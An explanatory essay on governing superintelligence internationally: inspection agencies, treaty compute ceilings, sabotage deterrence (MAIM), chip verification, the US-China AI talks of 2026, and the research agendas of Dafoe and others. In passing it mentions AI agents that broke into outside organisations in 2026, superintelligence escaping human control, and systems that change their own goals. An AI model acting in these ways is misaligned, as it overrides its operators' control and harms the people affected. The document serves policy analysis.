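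Three OpenAI leaders, including Altman and Sutskever, proposed an international inspection agency in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). The agency would oversee any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely a developer deployed its model. Companies could begin by following such rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then impose them. The three also suggested that developers might agree to limit how much capability grows each year. They didn't say which states would run the agency or how it would vote.

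The IAEA, the model for these proposals, checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. In February 2006 its governing board of 35 states voted 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. The IAEA has no power to impose penalties itself, and any permanent member of the Council can veto them there. Baruch had tried to rule out such vetoes. A similar agency for AI could expose a violation by the United States or China, where most of the leading developers are, but either country could veto the penalties. The IAEA also can't forbid a country to build a reactor, so an AI agency able to restrict deployment would need more authority than the IAEA has.

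Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes the agency in more detail. It would set standards, monitor compliance, and help poorer countries get access to AI. It would also inspect individual companies and data centres, whereas a rival proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues would certify whole countries, as international aviation and shipping bodies do.

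Critics say that governments don't agree on the danger, that software is too intangible to inspect, and that the IAEA has failed anyway. Belfield replies that tests of new models will supply evidence about the danger, that training needs huge and visible equipment, and that most assessments of the IAEA are favourable. The reply about equipment is the strongest. Better evidence won't determine how much risk a government will accept to gain an advantage over its rivals. The IAEA's record also shows that detecting a violation doesn't always stop a country from building a bomb. Its inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's nuclear declarations in 1992, but the country tested a bomb in 2006.

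To give countries a reason to cooperate, Belfield proposes a bargain like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most countries renounced the bomb and gained access to peaceful nuclear technology. Under this proposal, only countries whose regulation the agency had certified could import advanced AI chips. Many steps in making these chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each dual-use good that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

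Exporters hold the real authority under this bargain, because a board's approval does little for a country that nobody will sell to. The bargain is weakest against a country that can make its own chips. In November 2026, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said China was ordering few of the American chips it could still buy because it was building its own supply, though he thought it was probably many years behind (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

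### Sharing one project

States could also build advanced AI together and vote on each step. CERN, the European physics laboratory, gives each member state one vote on its council, although richer members pay more. Its founding convention bars it from military work and requires it to publish its results. Open publication suits particle physics, but an AI project that published everything would lose control of what it had made.

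Intelsat, the satellite consortium, gave the biggest users more votes. Under its interim agreements of 1964, the American member began with about 61% and could block any important decision. Permanent agreements replaced these in 1973. A member's votes then depended on how much it used the satellites, and no member of the governing board could cast more than 40% of the total. An important decision could pass in either of two ways:

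- At least four board members voted for it, and they held at least two-thirds of the votes.
- All the board members except three voted for it, however few votes they held.

Suppose the United States holds 40% of the votes on a board of 25. It can't decide anything alone. It can block the first route, because the other members have only 60%, but it can't block the second if 22 of them agree. The largest contributor therefore has strong influence but no absolute veto. An AI project could weight votes by computing power in the same way, but people in poor countries would then bear the risk with almost no votes. The same would be true if the world bought shares in AI companies.

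Belfield favours a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies. He argues that it would be more legitimate, secure, safe and peaceful, less threatening to others and harder to misuse than a project run by one company or one state. He is probably right about legitimacy. It is harder to see why China would find an American-led alliance unthreatening, and his plan leaves agreements with adversaries until the last of five phases.

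He sees these institutions as complementary. National regulation would come first, the agency would harmonise and check it, and access to chips would reward countries for taking part in both the agency and the project. He expects this to take years or decades. The plan depends on computing power remaining the main source of progress, and he accepts that the case for it would be much weaker if better algorithms or training spread over many sites changed that.

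### A ceiling by treaty

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, think that frontier development would end in disaster if an agency let it continue. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Aaron Scher and colleagues propose a treaty led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone who owned more than 16 H100s (a leading AI chip of 2023), or the equivalent, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. Because the treaty itself would set the limit, no board could approve a larger run unless the members first changed it.

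The limit on unmonitored chips has some practical basis. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their rated speed perform about 6 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so they would take about five years to reach the ceiling, though less than three weeks to pass 10²² operations.

The ceiling is a twentieth of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates was used to train GPT-4. But if the computing power needed for a given ability halves every eight months, developers could match GPT-4 without exceeding the ceiling within about three years. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research that makes AI more capable or cheaper to train. This would close the largest loophole, but it would also let governments decide what computer scientists may study. Countries that stayed outside the treaty would face escalating pressure, with force as the last resort.

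### Sabotage as a veto

States could use force without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, base a theory of deterrence on this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state seemed close to dominating the others through AI, or to losing control of it, its rivals would disable the project. Knowing this, no state would attempt such a project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already roughly in this position, because data centres are easy to attack.

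The response would escalate in steps:

1. Spies find out what the rival is building.
2. Insiders or hackers quietly damage its training runs or chips.
3. If that fails, open cyberattacks hit its data centres or their power supply.
4. As a last resort, the state attacks the data centres physically or threatens a wider conflict.

"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes that states announce this ladder in advance, build data centres far from cities, and accept some inspection so that rivals can tell ordinary AI work from a bid for dominance.

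The threat has to be very reliable when the prize is large. Let q be the chance that rivals notice a bid and stop it in time, G the gain from success and L the loss from being stopped. The bid is unattractive only if

q > G/(G + L)

If dominance is worth nine times the loss, q must exceed 90%. Suppose that rivals have an 80% chance of noticing in time and, if they do, an 80% chance of succeeding. Then q is 64%, and the threat deters only a state that values dominance at less than about 1.8 times its loss. (This calculation isn't from *Superintelligence Strategy*.)

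The hardest part of deterrence by sabotage may be noticing a dangerous project in time. Satellites can detect a data centre but not a better algorithm. If the last stage of development takes a week, a government that needs a month to confirm its suspicions will act too late. If it acts before confirming them, it will attack projects that were no threat. Any state capable of sabotage can stop a project, so the arrangement resembles a rule of unanimity among those states, and the most fearful one decides. Other states have no say, however many of their people are at risk.

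The risk of escalation makes the threat both dangerous and hard to believe. In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate if attacked, whereas MAIM requires it to strike first on the basis of an intelligence estimate, possibly against a country with nuclear weapons. If war seems likely to follow, L rises for the state that races, but its rivals also become less willing to carry out the threat. A threat of quiet sabotage is more believable, but a well-guarded project is more likely to survive sabotage than an open attack.

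Even successful deterrence may only delay the problem, since all sides could keep approaching superintelligence at a similar speed. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it was "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" over a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. If he is right, rivals would need to stop one another's projects even when none was ahead.

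### What inspectors could check

Agreed limits are safer than sabotage only if each side can tell whether the other is keeping to them. A verifier has to know how many advanced chips exist, where they are, and what they are computing. Governments can already locate some of these chips. Belfield estimates that a frontier data centre could draw five gigawatts by 2030, as much as a city of a million people. It would be hard to hide such a site from satellites. Nobody has a complete register of chips, so he proposes giving each one a unique number and recording who owns it.

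For the third job, he describes sending coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run, and the inspector learns nothing else about the work. If a state secretly used 1% of its declared chips, and each check on one of those chips was sure to expose it, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of catching it. Checks on declared chips would not reveal a hidden data centre, so states would also need chip records, spies, and employees willing to report it.

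Mauricio Baker and colleagues found in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI in six largely independent ways. These use security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and information from staff, including whistleblowers. Much of the technology doesn't exist yet or hasn't been seriously tested. Fist and colleagues want the US government to speed up this work so that countries that distrust each other could make an agreement. They also want the United States to extend its lead over China, partly to strengthen its bargaining position, though that may not make China more willing to open its data centres to inspection.

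A verifier's needs depend on the rule it enforces. An agency that monitors only the largest training runs could focus on five or ten companies, but enforcing the MIRI ceiling would require it to find computing clusters small enough to fit in a single cabinet.

### The talks of autumn 2026

On 23 September 2026, Altman and Amodei warned the UN Security Council about the dangers of AI, the Associated Press reported. The briefing created no obligations, and the Council could impose limits on AI only if none of its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, vetoed them.

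Meanwhile, the United States and China were talking directly. Bessent and China's vice premier He Lifeng led a first round of talks on AI that month, according to the Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (UDN). After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the two statements, which are almost the same except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the next exchange was due by November.

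The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says that if American AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might think it was an attack. The risk would be greater if both sides expected sabotage under MAIM.

The US government has to learn of an AI incident before it can warn China. The analyst Paul Triolo said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first have to make their AI companies report serious incidents and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. According to Fist and colleagues, the FRONTIER Act, which members of Congress introduced in July 2026, would require American developers to report critical incidents within 72 hours, even those involving models in internal use.

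Chinese officials seem to have wanted answers to similar questions. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, lists three aims for the November talks: a shared definition of major risks, rules on which incidents to report and how quickly, and a voice for more countries. Bessent said in a speech that month that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing models before release. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that he made no commitment to slow development. Two days before the presidents met again, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither side had said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

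Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication on AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent said that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should begin without them. VOA points out that no written statement from the summit contains this agreement. The governments still have to decide what counts as a major operation, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, and neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding covers how militaries use AI, but not whether anyone may build a more powerful system.

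Trump's own position was unclear. He said after the meeting that both leaders wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, but he also said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Three days before the summit, his Commerce Department had restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips.

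UDN reported that the Chinese and US governments had confirmed the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November. On 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri suggested in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that they next discuss what a developer must do before releasing a system. It is unclear whether officials met on the 27th or agreed on anything.

Before the summit, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Other countries were also joining rival groups. The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* reports that 37 countries had joined a Chinese-led AI cooperation organisation that began in July, while 26 had signed up to Pax Silica, a non-binding American initiative on chips and minerals. Kazakhstan belongs to both, and Australia and Singapore continued AI talks with Beijing after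 signing the latest American declaration.

At a forum in Hong Kong in early December, leading Chinese experts rejected calls from Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down AI, according to DonanımHaber's Turkish-language report *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Gao Wen, who sits on a national AI advisory committee, said development came first and restrictions should apply only to systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads an AI strategy institute, wanted to treat AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and compulsory incident reports.

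## How the strategic arguments became research agendas

American and Chinese officials spent the autumn of 2026 discussing which AI incidents to report and how to compare tests. A small group at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom worked, had begun listing questions like these about ten years earlier.

The group drew on the strategic arguments. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe traces his governance group to the institute's long-standing work on superintelligence, "most notably" Bostrom's book. His 2018 research agenda refers readers to the book's chapter on strategy and cites the racing model and Bostrom's paper on openness.

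### Advice for people who disagree

People with different politics will want different things from the governance of superintelligence. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, first drafted in 2016, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) try to advise all of them by asking how the prospect of superintelligence should change whatever political view a reader already holds.

They call this a "vector field" approach. In mathematics, a vector field attaches an arrow to every point in a space. Here each point is a political view, and the arrow shows which way that view should shift. Someone who now gives economic equality a weight of X should give it a weight of f(X) under the special circumstances of superintelligence. The method works only if f is fairly simple, for instance if it adds a similar amount to everyone's starting weight. If every ideology needed its own answer, the method would have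 no advantage over studying the ideologies one at a time.

Bostrom and colleagues also exclude advice that nobody would want everyone to follow. For example, superintelligence might give each of two countries more reason to attack the other, but neither would want both to follow advice to attack more.

They sort their conclusions under four headings. The first, efficiency, covers how to obtain the benefits of superintelligence without a disaster. It includes "conditional stabilization", which means that somebody should be able to prevent a catastrophic failure to cooperate if the world is heading for one. That might take intensive global surveillance, the suppression of dangerous knowledge, or a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. But someone has to judge whether the catastrophe is coming, and an actor who would gain worldwide power by saying that it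 is would be a poor judge.

The second heading, allocation, concerns who gets the wealth and power. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would share the risk, so anyone who cares about fairness should want her to share the benefits. Bostrom and colleagues derive a Risk Compensation Principle from this case, under which policymakers should consider paying people for being exposed to a risk, because full compensation after the harm may be impossible. The principle would give the girl a payment but no vote, so it would not satisfy the argument from consent.

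A stronger argument for spreading power widely is that most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives, although both come to one life on average. So while nobody knows who will build superintelligence first, most people have a selfish reason to want limits on what the winner can do.

Generosity would also become cheap for the winner. Paying everyone $40,000 a year with 5% of world output would require an economy 50 to 75 times as large as in 2017, which Bostrom and colleagues think superintelligence could plausibly produce. With a winner that rich, an increase in giving from nothing to 0.1% would matter far more than an increase from 0.1% to 10%. If rivals believed a promise to share on this scale, losing would seem less terrible to them, which would reduce enmity in the racing model.

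Under the third heading, population, the paper considers digital minds that deserve moral concern. If such minds could copy themselves at will, it would be harder to give everyone affected a say. If they could also vote, they might soon outnumber human voters, and a democracy would have to deny some persons an equal vote, restrict copying, or let political power go to whoever could pay for the most copies.

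The last heading, process, bears most directly on who decides. Bostrom and colleagues want decision-makers with wisdom and technical understanding who can act quickly, if necessary by imposing global rules much faster than states can negotiate a treaty. Alternatively, they suggest slowing development until slower procedures can keep up. The paper does not choose between these options. Fast decisions favour a small expert body, while slower development leaves time for legislatures, treaties and citizens' assemblies.

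An AI "super-persuader" might be able to talk almost anyone into almost any deal, which is a problem for anyone who relies on consent. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that consent might then count only if the person had a qualified AI adviser. The same worry applies to public approval of AI, since a developer could use such a system to win the approval it needed.

### Dafoe's agenda

Dafoe called for urgent research on "AI grand strategy" in a 2017 talk to a conference of effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He drafted his agenda that July and published it in August 2018.

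*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) begins with a laboratory that believes a big push could give it superhuman abilities in areas such as hacking or military strategy within 6 to 24 months. Dafoe asks what the laboratory, governments and everyone else would need to know by then. He divides the research into three parts and compares them to planning a new city. The technical landscape corresponds to the price and strength of steel, AI politics to the competing aims of developers, residents and businesses, and ideal governance to the master plan they would agree on if they could cooperate.

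The cost of making AI safe is a technical question that affects how much government is needed. If developers could reliably prevent catastrophe for an extra 1% to 10% of a system's cost, the problem might be manageable without radical new institutions. If safety cost more than the system itself, Dafoe thinks the world might need much more extreme measures. Nobody knew the figure in 2018, and developers still disagree about it.

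His questions about politics include whether a race is more dangerous when the leader's margin is small, whether a leader can keep its lead by closing off its research, and how much it can know about its rivals. He also asks what might end a race, and describes four kinds of international body, each with more authority than the one before:

- an agency that sets safety standards
- an agency that also checks compliance and authorises states to punish violations
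- an agency strong enough to enforce the rules itself
- an agency that controls the dangerous technology, as the Atomic Development Authority would have done.

On ideal governance, he asks "who is entitled to make what decisions, under what conditions, by what voting rules". He admits this is the least developed part of the agenda and of the field. A Future of Humanity Institute essay uses the term "constitution design" for one part of this problem, how a developer should arrange control over its superintelligence and share the proceeds.

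The agenda also contained little advice for the near term. In slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), Dafoe added a fourth heading, policy, for turning long-term goals into steps governments could take soon.

### What became of the questions

Dafoe helped answer two of his own questions, in his papers with Zaidi and with Stafford and Trager. The other work in the table is relevant to his questions, but that alone doesn't show that his agenda inspired it.

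| Question in 2018 | Later work | State of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is a close race always more dangerous? | Stafford, Trager and Dafoe; Emery-Xu and colleagues | No; it depends on how hostile the rivals are and how much a small lead counts |
| Why did the Baruch Plan fail? | Zaidi and Dafoe | Good history, uncertain lessons for AI |
| How does performance grow with computing power and data? | Published scaling studies; Epoch AI | Much better understood, but companies now publish less |
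| Can rivals check an agreement? | Baker and colleagues | Several methods on paper, few tested |
| Who should decide, and by what vote? | Belfield; Hastings-Woodhouse | Detailed designs that no government has adopted |

Brain emulation, which Bostrom had treated as a serious rival to AI in 2014, largely disappeared from the research agendas. Dafoe lists other technologies that might matter strategically, including quantum computing, genetic enhancement and hypersonic missiles, but he leaves out emulation without giving a reason. The rapid progress of neural networks probably made the choice between the two routes seem less urgent, although it did not refute Bostrom's argument about them.

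Some of Dafoe's expectations now look too optimistic. He thought states would cooperate more easily if they saw a shared danger, trusted one another and could quickly detect cheating. He expected cheating to be hard to detect for AI, but was somewhat reassured by relations between China and the West, which he considered fairly cooperative by the standards of earlier arms races. Four years later, the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China.

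He also paid more attention to governments closing off AI research than to companies doing it. In 2018 most basic research was public, but OpenAI and others later withheld much of theirs. The agenda has little on what a company may do with a finished model before releasing it, which became a pressing question after the break-ins of 2026.

### Agendas for particular decisions

By late 2023 the field was large enough for a long literature review, *Advanced AI governance*, which separates research on the problem from options and proposals for dealing with it. Later agendas tend to support more specific decisions.

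A regulator deciding whether to adopt a rule needs to know whether anyone can enforce it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) addresses this. It defines technical AI governance as technical analysis and tools that support effective governance. These can show where action is needed, test whether a proposed action would work, and provide ways to enforce a rule or reward compliance. For example, a treaty that limits training runs needs a way to detect secret ones.

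Such work can transfer some real authority from developers to outsiders, because a regulator with its own tests relies less on the developer's account. But it can't settle who should have formal authority, because the same monitoring device could serve an elected government, a dictatorship or a group of companies protecting their market.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) focus on whether to halt frontier AI altogether. They belong to the governance team at MIRI, which later proposed the treaty limiting the size of training runs. They cite the technical governance paper as one of the two earlier works most similar to their own. Their agenda lists about 400 research questions across four scenarios. They take the idea of a US national project from Aschenbrenner and Amodei, and compare their sabotage scenario to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's theory of deterrence.

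The risk ratings below are theirs. The second column adds who would mainly decide in each scenario.

| Scenario | Who would mainly decide | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch, then a halt | States acting together | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | US government | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | Companies | High | High | Medium | Medium |
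| Threat of sabotage | Any state able to sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Lock-in means the world gets stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a lasting global dictatorship. The off switch is the legal, technical and institutional means to stop dangerous AI projects worldwide. Barnett and Scher want governments to build it now and decide later whether to use it, so that people who disagree about the danger can still support building it. They themselves favour a halt that might last decades.

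The ratings make the halt look safer than it may be, because Barnett and Scher mainly rate each scenario as described and list the difficulty of achieving a halt separately, as a drawback. A halt that some countries secretly broke would not deserve three "low" ratings. The ratings also reflect their belief that superintelligence built soon would escape human control by default, a belief that many developers reject.

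Their priority questions include how to design the off switch, how to monitor computing power during a halt, and how a national project could recognise that its own strategy was too dangerous. They mark some questions as better suited to people inside the US government or AI companies. This is sensible because those people have the information, but outsiders may then depend on answers from people whose projects they want to restrain. None of the priority questions is directly about who could press the switch, although a detailed design would have to include this.

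Forethought's agenda covers decisions that people might face even if AI stayed under control. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI that can speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. People would then quickly face a series of choices that are hard to reverse, about new weapons, AI-assisted dictatorship, claims to resources in space and the rights of digital minds. It might be wise to postpone some choices until AI can give better advice, but others can't wait because whoever moves first may settle them for everyone. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want some institutions and rules in place before this progress begins.

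The 2026 recommendations by Fist and colleagues are closer to a work plan for the US government. They concern when and how to slow the automation of AI research, and span seven areas, from transparency to diplomacy. They look for measures that would be worth taking even if slowing down turned out to be a mistake. Besides not putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, such a measure should:

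- aim only at AI development that could do serious and irreversible harm
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research never becomes dangerous
- not create a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse.

These tests favour gathering information over giving anyone a power to refuse. Fist and colleagues want companies to publish more about how AI improves and how much of their research it does, but would legally require disclosure only on subjects such as risk management and incidents. They point to the FRONTIER Act, which would require a developer to publish how it considers risk assessments before using a model internally, and to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from that use. Companies would still decide whether to use a model internally, but officials would learn more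 about a decision that companies now make largely in private.

### A small circle?

Critics object that a small, connected group of researchers and funders centred the subject on catastrophe and a few laboratories. There is good evidence of the connections. In its 2018 annual report, GovAI, Dafoe's group, thanks three funders: the Open Philanthropy Project, the Leverhulme Trust and the Future of Life Institute. In his agenda, Dafoe quotes Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy on how large AI's effects might be, and singles him out for thanks. He also thanks Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic; Helen Toner, who later joined OpenAI's board; and Rose Hadshar, now at Forethought. Dafoe later joined Google DeepMind.

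Some of the funding came from outside this circle. The European Research Council, a public body, helped pay for *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, and the Leverhulme Trust supports research in many fields.

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp made a version of the criticism from inside the field in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argued that the dominant approach to existential risk rests on moral views that most of the world doesn't share, and that a narrow group should not choose which risks everyone takes or what people give up to avoid them. In a 2023 reply to an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that asked for a six-month pause, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues called for attention to harms that companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and using people's data without permission. They also said that the people most affected should help shape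 the rules.

In the preface to his agenda, Dafoe says he concentrates on extreme risks partly because markets are less likely to deal with them and preparation can't wait, though he adds that they may not be the most important risks. The agenda also covers inequality, lost jobs, surveillance and repression. But he considers the questions about domestic politics generally less relevant if AGI arrives within ten years, so his view of the timing still gives these subjects lower priority.

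Dafoe has also repeatedly asked for wider participation. The abstract of his talk at Stanford's CISAC, *Governing the AI Revolution*, calls for the full range of social science and policy expertise. His overview chapter *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2022) argues that the field should have a broad and ambitious scope. His 2018 agenda tells researchers to learn from political scientists and recruit them, and not to reinvent good government. These are real invitations, but the people invited arrived after others had chosen the main questions.

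Another reply is that an argument can be sound whoever pays for it. The racing model doesn't depend on its authors' friendships, and the break-ins of 2026 showed that AI agents could attack outside organisations without anyone intending it. Studying a few laboratories also makes sense while only a few can afford to train the most capable models. A government would still have to decide how to weigh a small chance of catastrophe against harms that are already happening.

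The criticism is strongest on the question of whom the research serves. Bostrom and colleagues tried to stay neutral among views common "amongst influential actors", a group that does not include the girl in Azerbaijan. Barnett and Scher write for US national security officials and other governance researchers, and Fist and colleagues write mainly for the US government and AI companies. Researchers writing for a parliament in Kenya or Indonesia might well start by asking how a country with no frontier developer can refuse a risk created by another country's companies.
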